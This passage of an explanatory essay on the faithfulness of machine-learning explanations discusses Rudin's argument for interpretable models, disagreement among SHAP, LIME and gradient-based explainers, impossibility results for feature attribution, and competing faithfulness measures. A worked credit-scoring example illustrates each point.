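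3. People who don't know where it is wrong can't trust it, and so can't trust the black box either.
4. Interpretable models give faithful explanations of themselves, and are usually just as accurate.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Step 1 is true of the black box's behaviour but not of its computation. Two programs can return the same output for every input but compute it differently, so matching all of the black box's outputs would not show how it works. This hardly weakens Rudin's argument, because if a readable model makes all the same predictions, a lender might as well use it instead.

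Step 2 is much weaker. It holds for the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model meant to replicate most of what the black box does. But an explanation can also be simple because it covers less. The Anchors rule is shorter than the credit model, and it is true of the two combinations of factors it applies to. It doesn't apply to the other 14.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an interpretation loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure how faithful an interpretation is. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for one region of the inputs but not another.

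A partial explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs. Rudin gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but they don't show how it used them.

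The Anchors rule has a similar limit. An applicant who is told she was refused for a short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency might expect approval once the delinquency is off her record. But if she has all four factors, removing the delinquency would still leave her with 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points, and the creditor refuses anyone with more than 6. The rule correctly lists factors that were enough for a refusal, but it doesn't show what she should change to be approved.

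For step 3, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. Whether this follows depends on who is relying on the explanation. The lender can run both models on each application and withhold the explanation whenever the outputs differ, but the applicant can't. The check also wouldn't catch an explanation that matches the black box's output but gives the wrong reason for it, like the race rule.

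Untrustworthy explanations also don't show that a model is untrustworthy, since people can have other grounds for trusting it, such as test results. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) mention the view that extensive testing makes it less important to understand how a system works, but object that nobody knows how much testing is enough.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

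Step 4 carries most of the weight. Its claim about faithfulness is safe for a three-line rule list, but the graph networks show that it isn't safe for everything that people sell as interpretable. The claim about accuracy is more controversial. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, give the usual view, which is that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, and that this is why people want post-hoc explanations. Rudin calls the idea that there must be a trade-off a myth. She offers several pieces of evidence:

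- The three CORELS rules had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.
- In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team to correct the data, which improved performance significantly.
- In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations.

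The COMPAS comparison is good evidence that secrecy doesn't make a model more accurate, but it doesn't test a complicated learned model. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The other two examples do bear on complexity. Both use structured data, or tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Rudin worked on the electrical-grid project and on the model that won a prize in the competition.

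She also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which together she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This explains why good simple models might be common, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any given task, and finding one can be computationally hard.

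Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images. She proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which parts matched but not why.

Rudin and her opponents may largely have different kinds of data in mind. For loans, bail and other decisions based on a table of meaningful columns, she makes a strong case for trying an interpretable model first. Her case doesn't depend on the claim that all simpler explanations are wrong. She also proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would help to settle the dispute for each application.

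### When explainers disagree

Organisations that use post-hoc explanations can usually choose from several explainers. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four on a single prediction. A neural network trained on the "Pima Indians" dataset had predicted that a patient was diabetic. The explainers were LIME; SHAP; Gradients, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature; and Integrated Gradients, which adds up these responses along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

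The four explanations conflicted. Under SHAP, the patient's body mass index (BMI) counted against diabetes, but under Integrated Gradients it counted in favour of diabetes. A doctor who saw only the first explanation would draw the opposite conclusion from a doctor who saw only the second.

This can happen even when an explainer works correctly. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of diabetes for each point of BMI, and a patient has a BMI of 30 in a population that averages 32. SHAP compares the patient with the population, so BMI gets 0.1 × (30 − 32) = −0.2. Integrated Gradients often uses a baseline of zero, which gives 0.1 × (30 − 0) = +3. Both values are correct for their baselines, but a BMI of zero is impossible, so doctors are unlikely to find the second comparison useful.

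Rawal and colleagues point to another possible cause. LIME and SHAP often run the model on artificial inputs that don't resemble real patients, and the model may behave erratically on them. Their metric, AXE, takes the features with the largest attributions and checks how well the model's output can be predicted from patients with similar values of those features. For this patient, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and Gradients 0.4. But AXE doesn't account for whether an attribution is positive or negative, so it can't resolve the disagreement about BMI.

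Krishna and colleagues studied how often practitioners run into such conflicts. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all of them thought that the raw numbers from different explainers weren't comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, of which the simplest is

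feature agreement = (number of features that are in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If one explainer's top three features are glucose, BMI and age, and another's are glucose, BMI and blood pressure, their feature agreement is 2/3. If the two give BMI opposite signs, feature agreement stays at 2/3, but a measure that also requires the signs to match would fall to 1/3.

Tests on four datasets, with six explainers and eight models, confirmed that disagreement was common. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples were small, and the interviewees all worked in US technology and finance companies, but they used explainers in their daily work.

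### What an attribution can't tell you

Choosing a method with good mathematical properties may not avoid these conflicts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two popular properties don't help users determine how the output would change if a feature changed, which is a very common question.

A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

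The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose two models use only age, and both output 1 at the baseline age of 20 and 3 at a person's age of 50. A complete method must give age an attribution of 3 − 1 = 2 in both cases. But model A's output rises steadily and is still rising at 50, while model B's peaks at 4 at age 40 and is falling by 50. A slightly older person would get a higher output from A and a lower one from B. Because the attribution is the same for both models, the user can't use it to predict which change to expect.

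Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rising" when the output is rising, and specificity is the probability of answering "falling" when it is falling. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that the user might be facing. Suppose the user answers "rising" with probability *h* after seeing an attribution of 2. Sensitivity can't then be higher than *h*, because of model A, and specificity can't be higher than 1 − *h*, because of model B. Therefore

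sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1. Under the theorem, such pairs of models always exist if the models can bend enough times, as neural networks usually can, and the baseline includes values some distance from the case in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero SHAP-type values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. An attribution of zero doesn't imply this in general, because a model's output can rise and then fall back between the baseline and the patient.

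The credit model is too simple for the theorem to apply, but it allows the same mistake. SHAP splits the 4 points for the combination of short history and high utilisation equally, so the denied applicant's attributions are 2 for each of those, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. She would naturally start with the delinquency, but removing it leaves her with 6.5 points and another refusal. Reducing her utilisation removes all 4 points, which leaves 5.5 and gets her approved. Short history and high utilisation have the lowest attributions, yet they are the only factors that can change the decision on their own.

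The theorem shows that SHAP's numbers measure something other than what the user asked about, not that they are false. Attributions work for linear models, and Gradients works for questions about extremely small changes. LIME is a local approximation, so it has problems with changes outside its neighbourhood. The theorem is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that complete and linear methods can also fail on average, including in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times with the feature changed. For the denied applicant, four runs would be enough to test each factor on its own.

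*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising, because a linear summary can't capture a very complex model. The paper's own theorems show that attribution already fails for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving a group of features a single number instead. In the credit model, this would mean reporting 4 points for history and utilisation together, which describes the model better than reporting 2 points for each.

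### Criteria for robust explanations

Philosophers of science Schuster and Boge ask when agreement between explanations is a reason to believe them. Scientists trust a result more if several methods with different weaknesses produce it. The same reasoning suggests that an explanation is more credible if LIME, SHAP and a saliency map all support it. But several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each must first pass a test of its own.

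Write *z* for a case (an input together with the model's output), *X*(*z*) and *Y*(*z*) for the explanations that two methods give of it, *d* for the distance between two explanations and *d*′ for the distance between two cases. The criteria are:

| | Same or similar cases | Different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method robustness (one method) | If *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) is small, so is *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) | If *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) is large, so is *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) |
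| Explanatory robustness (two methods) | *d*(*X*(*z*), *Y*(*z*)) is small | If *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) is large, so is *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *Y*(*z*₂)) |

What counts as small or large depends on the context, and comparing explanations may require converting them into a common form first. Corresponding criteria exist for explanations of whole models, and weaker versions allow a few different cases to share an explanation.

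Methods that give the same explanation for everything fail the test in the column for different cases. The saliency maps for the husky and the flute fail it, as do several kinds of saliency map that looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or had random parameters. Other maps fail the test for similar cases, because adding a constant to every input changed the explanation but not the prediction.

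The two explanations of the diabetes prediction disagree about BMI, but this need not count against either of them. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same explanatory goal, and methods with different baselines arguably don't. Agreement also means less if someone has engineered it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models that lets developers control how much explainers disagree. This might produce models that are easier to explain, but the explainers' agreement would no longer be an independent check.

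Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary for trustworthy explanations and acknowledge that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. They ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. The coloured-node network shows how an explanation could meet them and still be wrong. It gives a violet node as the explanation for every positive graph and a green node for every negative one. These explanations are perfectly consistent if cases count as different when their outputs differ, but neither node has anything to do with the answer.

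## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Consistency and agreement don't show that an explanation is correct, so researchers usually test faithfulness by experiment. They change the parts of the input named in an explanation, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The many ways of doing this often rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The credit model from the first section can illustrate why. Its behaviour doesn't have to be estimated, so sampling error can't cause the disagreement.

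### Shapley values for the credit model

Shanklin and colleagues test Baseline Shapley, a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give a refused applicant. It is a form of SHAP that compares the refused applicant with a single approved reference applicant. Adding a factor means switching it from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's.

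Four factors can switch in 24 orders. Past delinquency adds 3 points in all of them, and many inquiries always add 2.5. A short history adds 4 points if high utilisation has already switched, and nothing otherwise. Utilisation comes earlier in half of the orders, so the history's average contribution is

(12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2

Utilisation also gets 2, by the same reasoning. The four contributions are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which add up to the full gap of 9.5. A notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries.

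### Three tests of a pair of reasons

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for explanations that pick out a set of features. Write *s* for the model's score for the output being explained, *x* for the input and *R* for the chosen features. Then

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when you remove the chosen features. A large fall means the output depended on them, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when you keep only those features. A small fall means they were nearly enough by themselves, so lower is better, despite the name.

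DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where removing a feature means deleting a word. In the credit model, it means replacing the applicant's value with the reference applicant's. Their score was the probability of the predicted class, while the score here is the log-odds. The same pair comes first with either score, because each measure makes a single comparison and the probability always rises with the log-odds.

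Removing delinquency and inquiries takes away 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 points, and keeping only those two takes away 4. Removing utilisation and delinquency takes away 4 + 3 = 7 points, because the 4 points for history and utilisation require both features. Keeping only utilisation and delinquency leaves just the 3 points for delinquency, a fall of 6.5.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* also defines a measure called sufficiency, but it is a different quantity. This one, local sufficiency, is the same as the precision of an Anchors rule. To calculate it, assume again that all 16 combinations are equally common and that the creditor refuses anyone with more than 6 points. Four combinations include both delinquency and inquiries, and only one of the four leads to a refusal, which gives 25%. The three measures score the six possible pairs as follows:

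| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Local sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 5.5 | **75%** |
| Short history, past delinquency | **7** | 6.5 | 50% |
| High utilisation, past delinquency | **7** | 6.5 | 50% |
| Short history, many inquiries | 6.5 | 7 | 50% |
| High utilisation, many inquiries | 6.5 | 7 | 50% |
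| Past delinquency, many inquiries | 5.5 | **4** | 25% |

Each measure ranks a different pair first. One of the two measures called "sufficiency" ranks the Shapley pair first, and the other ranks it last. On its own, this pair contributes 5.5 points to the score, more than any other pair, but that isn't enough for a refusal.

The measures disagree because history and utilisation interact. Suppose instead that each added 2 points independently of the other. Comprehensiveness would then be the total effect of the named factors, and sufficiency would be the 9.5-point gap minus that total, so the pair that scored best on one measure would always score best on the other. In the actual model, the two scores for utilisation and delinquency add up to 13.5 instead of 9.5. When the two scores don't add up to the gap, the model's factors must interact.

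### Explanations that give away the answer

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* pairs local sufficiency with a second measure, consistency. Write *f* for the model, *e*(*x*) for the explanation of *x*, and *x*′ for an input drawn at random from those that occur in practice:

consistency = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*)

local sufficiency = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) is true of *x*′

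Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency covers only the other photographs that get the same explanation, while local sufficiency covers every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

Consistency, averaged over all inputs, is how often a person who sees only the explanations would guess the output correctly if they chose each possible output as often as it occurs with that explanation. SHAP has perfect consistency because its attributions and a fixed constant add up to the output, so two inputs with the same attributions must have the same output. LIME doesn't have this guarantee.

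Perfect consistency is a weak result, though, because an explanation can achieve it by encoding the answer, as the explanations from the previous section's coloured-node network do. However, every graph contains a violet node, so if half of the graphs are positive, the explanation "contains a violet node" has a local sufficiency of only 50%.

Both measures depend on which inputs occur in practice. An explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials might score well in North America but badly in Australia. A faithfulness score from one population may therefore not hold for another, even if the model and the explainer stay the same.

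### Scoring the numbers and the order

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the size of the attributions, apart from using them to pick the top features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attributions as predictions of how the score will change:

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the list of attributions, and *I* is a randomly chosen change, given as the amount to subtract from each feature. The product *φ* · *I* multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results to give the predicted fall in the score. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

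Somebody has to decide which changes to try. Compare the Shapley contributions with a simpler list that gives each factor the fall in the score when you remove it alone:

| Attributions for history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries | Infidelity, removing one factor at a time | Infidelity, over all 16 possible removals |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 (Shapley) | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 (each removed alone) | 0 | 4 |

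The simpler list predicts every single removal correctly, whereas Shapley is off by 2 for history and by 2 for utilisation, so Shapley's infidelity over the four single removals is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. When history and utilisation are both removed, the simpler list predicts that they cause a fall of 8 points, but the actual fall is 4. This error of 4 occurs in 4 of the 16 possible removals, so the simpler list's infidelity over all 16 is (4 × 4²)/16 = 4. No list of four numbers can predict all 16 correctly, because removing history, utilisation or both causes the same 4-point fall.

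Deletion and insertion curves test only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. For images, the deletion procedure blacks out pixels, starting with the one ranked most important, and records the model's score along the way. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

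Ranking A below orders the features by Shapley value: delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation. Ranking B uses a different order: utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history. The scores are points above the reference applicant, and a plain average replaces the area.

| Curve | Start | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranking A | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
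| Deletion, ranking B | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | **3.5** |
| Insertion, ranking A | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | **4.7** |
| Insertion, ranking B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

Ranking B does better on deletion, and ranking A does better on insertion. Removing utilisation early helps a ranking on deletion because the combination loses all its points at once, but restoring it early doesn't help on insertion because it adds nothing until the history is present too.

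### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues show that a measure of this kind consists of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

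| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | attributions predict the change in score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | larger total attributions go with larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | chosen features removed | the score falls | single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top features altered step by step | the score falls | average |
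| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top features | the score changes in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only chosen features kept | the score stays high | single comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored step by step | the score is high | average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to the other features | the score hardly changes | average |

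Small differences between the measures in this table can change which explanations score well. The prediction gap on important features counts a change in either direction. Suppose the credit model also lowered the risk score for people who had held their job for a long time. An explanation that named time in the job as a reason for a refusal could do well on the prediction gap, because altering that feature would change the score considerably. It would do badly on comprehensiveness, because removing the feature would raise the risk score rather than lower it.

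Shanklin and colleagues prove that ranking reasons by their Shapley contributions gives the same order as ranking them by a version of faithfulness correlation that weights the groups of removed factors in a particular way. By that measure, delinquency and inquiries are the best pair by construction. A lender that chose its reasons with Baseline Shapley and then checked them with this measure would pass every time.

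### An incomplete concept or noisy readings

Measures of faithfulness could disagree for several reasons. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, for instance whether it concerns the model's internal computation or only its outputs. They might share one idea that is too vague to test and make it precise in different ways. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect procedures, whose errors lead to slightly different results.

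Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree mainly because "faithfulness" is vague. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores on a chosen set of inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they differ in what they take the explanation to mean. The explanation in the first section could mean either that the refusal depended on the named factors or that those factors were enough to produce it. Requiring the explanation to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning to test.

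Averaging several faithfulness measures would give a lender a more accurate estimate if they were all noisy readings of the same quantity. But if they measure different properties, the average measures none of them, and the lender has to choose the property that fits the purpose of the explanation.

I think the credit model settles part of this dispute. Its measures disagree even though they have no noise, so noise can't be the only cause. Shanklin and colleagues also construct a model with four features and three explanations, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. But they accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, may introduce measurement error in one setting and change what the measure means in another.

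*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) takes the opposing view that there is a single optimal explanation. It proves that an explanation meeting a certain condition is the best possible on ten faithfulness measures at once, including deletion, insertion and a version of infidelity. The condition is roughly that when removing one group of features changes the output more than removing another, the first group's attributions must have the larger total.

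The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and for the credit model it doesn't:

1. Removing history alone changes the score by 4, and removing delinquency alone changes it by 3. History must therefore have a larger attribution than delinquency.
2. Removing utilisation alone changes the score by 4, and removing inquiries alone changes it by 2.5. Utilisation must therefore have a larger attribution than inquiries.
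3. It follows that history and utilisation together must have a larger total than delinquency and inquiries.
4. But removing history and utilisation together changes the score by only 4, and removing the other pair changes it by 5.5. Their total must therefore be smaller.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. If even two factors interact, no explanation can be best on every measure, and real networks presumably contain many interactions.

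Guo and colleagues also train a neural network to approximate the optimal explanation, and report that it had the highest overall faithfulness on ten measures across 12 tasks. This may well be a useful compromise, but they used the same ten measures to select the network's training examples and trained it to maximise one of them directly, so its high scores are partly a result of the training. Once trained, the network also explains outputs without querying the model. If a company updated its model without retraining the network, the explanations would stay the same.

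### Choosing a measure for a purpose

If no explanation is best on every measure, the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. Suppose the refused applicant's card utilisation was recorded wrongly because of a clerical error. A notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries gives her no reason to check the utilisation figure, although correcting it would remove 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the Shapley ranking when the purpose is to help people find errors.

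The effect of removing each factor alone isn't always a better guide, however. Suppose the 4 points applied if the history was short *or* the utilisation was high. Removing either one would change nothing, because the other would keep the points in place, so both would get zero even though together they account for 4 points. Baseline Shapley would again give them 2 each, which seems more sensible here.

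The reference applicant is also a choice. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with an approved one who also has high utilisation. Utilisation then contributes nothing because it is the same for both, and the short history gets all 4 points. The contributions become 4, 0, 3 and 2.5, so the notice would name the history and the delinquency instead, even though the model and the refused applicant haven't changed.

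Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a rejected applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold, since she wants to know why she fell short of it. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for this, but their own illustration uses a reference applicant with a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every factor. The rejected applicant would then learn how she differs from someone who qualified easily.

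### Inputs that never occur

Removing features also creates artificial inputs. The credit formula gives a sensible score for any of them, but a trained network may not. Deleting "not" and "bad" from "This movie is not bad" leaves "This movie is". If the score changes, the model may have relied on the missing words, or it may just be responding oddly to an incomplete sentence, and a deletion-based measure can't separate the two causes.

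Tabular data has the same problem. If you replace a 60-year-old's age with the average of 35 but keep her 38 years of work experience, the model scores a person whose work experience exceeds her age. The more closely two features are related, the more likely changing only one of them is to produce an impossible case.

Researchers remove features in different ways. Comprehensiveness deletes words, deletion curves set pixels to zero, insertion curves use a blurred image, and other measures use random values or an average. Each method produces a different kind of unnatural input, so changing the method could change which explanation scores best. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies of how such inputs affect the results. The AXE metric from the previous section avoids the problem by comparing a patient only with other real patients, but it doesn't directly test what happens when a feature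 changes.

Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, which was to remove the top-ranked features from the data and retrain the model. The new model is trained on data with gaps, so inputs with gaps no longer differ from its training data. If it performs about as well as the original, the removed features can't have been essential to the task.

But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a lender's data includes both monthly and yearly income, and the original model uses only the monthly figure. An explanation that attributes its predictions to the monthly figure is faithful. But if that figure is removed and the model is retrained, the new model can use yearly income and do just as well, which makes the faithful explanation look wrong. Retraining tests which information the task requires, which isn't always the information a given model used.

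### Testing the explainers and the measures

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing the correct one by checking whether it changes when something it should depend on changes. The best-known check of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones. A faithful explanation should then change, but several kinds of saliency map hardly did, as the previous section described. This is strong evidence against those methods, but passing the check shows only that an explanation depends on the parameters in some way.

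*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) takes the work on randomisation and retraining as a warning that deletion-based measures can give good scores to explanations unrelated to the model. It also mentions a more direct approach for text, in which researchers plant a shortcut, for instance by adding a made-up word to every positive review, and train a model on the result. If the model comes to rely on the word, the researchers know that a faithful explanation should highlight it. The weakness is that a planted word is much easier to find than the subtle patterns models usually learn.

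Other studies test the measures themselves. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the field that assesses psychological questionnaires, and found that measures for saliency maps don't all capture the same notion of fidelity. Chan and colleagues compared measures by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable measures. Shanklin and colleagues point out a limit that applies to all this work, which is that even a very reliable measure can measure the wrong thing for the use at hand.

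In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, one of the larger comparisons, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 32 datasets. They explained selected predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the output changes.

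They used two measures of faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate compares the attributions with the changes in the output when features are altered, and runs from −1 to 1. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, like a deletion curve. Average Sensitivity, which isn't a measure of faithfulness, is how much the explanation changes when someone alters the input slightly. They split the results into 20 groups, according to how well the models performed and whether all of them got the case right or all got it wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest group averages, with Faithfulness Estimate in its original direction:

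| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average Sensitivity (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

Feature Ablation does far better than the other two explainers on Faithfulness Estimate, but all three score almost the same on Selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the explainer and the measure both alter features and record the change. If so, the score mostly shows that two similar calculations agree. The attributions 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 had zero infidelity under single removals for the same reason.

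LIME's poor results may also be partly due to its settings, and different settings might have changed the ranking. Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow neighbourhood and 200 samples per case, and they note that a neighbourhood can be too narrow to capture how the model behaves.

The data can matter more than the choice of explainer. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the data about equally well. Each explainer violated faithfulness in 6% of tests on a dataset of California house prices, but on a wine quality dataset SHAP did so in 26% of tests and LIME in 20%. A rank-based version of the faithfulness score, which is about 0 for random attributions, was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. A claim that SHAP is faithful therefore means little unless it names the dataset and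 the measure.

### Stable explanations

An explanation that changes completely after a tiny change to the input seems hard to rely on. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index to measure this. It is based on drift, the average distance between an explanation and the explanations of slightly altered versions of the same case:

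reliability index = 1 / (1 + drift)

An explanation that never changes has a drift of 0 and an index of 1, and a drift of 1 gives an index of 0.5. Separate versions cover small amounts of noise, duplicated features, updates to the model, gradual shifts in the data and successive moments in time. If a dataset duplicates temperature by giving it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the importance of temperature shouldn't depend on whether someone removes one of the columns.

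Despite its name, the index measures the stability of explanations, not the reliability of the model or the faithfulness of the explanations. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same list for every input gets a perfect score. In one of their tests, they used explanations to pick features for a simple predictive model. The constant explainer had a perfect index over time, but the features it picked had no predictive value (an *R*² of about 0, where 1 is a perfect prediction). A gradient-based explainer had an index of only 0.21, yet the model using its features reached an *R*² of 0.87.

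Their other numbers need some caution. The method they favour has zero drift by construction, and one drift value for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. On recordings of brain activity, random attributions drifted less over time (0.004) than those of SHAP (0.012) or Integrated Gradients (0.024). Since random attributions scored better than both explainers, drift isn't much use for choosing an explainer, at least in that setting.

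Pereira and colleagues' results also show that a more stable explanation method can score lower on faithfulness. LIME was much more stable than Kernel SHAP in all 20 groups, but had the lower Faithfulness Estimate in 19 of them. Rare failures can also be hard to see in an average. In one group, Feature Ablation's Average Sensitivity stayed below 0.9 for every model, while the largest single change for one model was 72.6.

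Some instability in explanations is correct. Suppose two applicants with short histories fall on either side of the cut-off for high utilisation, one just below it and one just above. The applicant above it gets 4 more points, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. A smoother explanation would look more reliable but would misrepresent the model, whose output changes abruptly at the cut-off. Instability is worrying mainly when the model behaves almost identically in both cases.

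### Right on average, wrong for the applicant

Fidelity error is the average error of an explanation like LIME's over inputs near the case being explained. It can be low even if the explanation is wrong about the case itself. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME's explanations systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the input being explained, yet LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods. They attribute this to LIME not having to match that output.

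The credit model shows how this can happen. If we weight all 16 combinations equally, the linear formula that fits the model best, in points above the reference applicant, is

−1 + 2*h* + 2*u* + 3*d* + 2.5*q*

The formula's error is exactly 1 point for every combination, so its average squared error is 1. An applicant with a short history, high utilisation and many inquiries, but no delinquency, gets 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points from the model, and the creditor refuses her. The formula gives her −1 + 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 5.5 points, which would mean an approval. So the formula with the lowest average error gives the wrong result for the decision she wants explained.

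Adding 1 to the formula removes its constant and makes it exactly right for her. But its average squared error rises from 1 to 2, because it is now off by 2 points for everyone who has a short history or high utilisation but not both. An evaluator who looked only at average error would prefer the original formula, even though it contradicts her refusal.

Koriche and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's output exactly for the case it explains, and to use at most a set number of features, *k*. They judge the explanation by its relevance error. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the probability that another case that fits the explanation gets a different output. In their example, an applicant is approved because of an income of at least $65,000 and a low debt-to-income ratio. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions are refused, the relevance error is 0.02. For an explanation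 that only lists conditions, the relevance error equals 1 minus the local sufficiency.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally infeasible for neural networks in general, so their methods minimise the fidelity error under these two requirements instead. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + *e*^(−*σ*))^*k* × fidelity error

where *σ* sets how closely the test cases cluster around the case being explained. With five features and a fairly tight cluster (*σ* = 2), the relevance error is at most about 1.9 times the fidelity error. With no clustering at all (*σ* = 0), the factor is 2⁵ = 32, and the guarantee is worth very little. In their experiments, both of their methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, though LIME wasn't designed to minimise it.

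## How much of a language model's internal computation is explained

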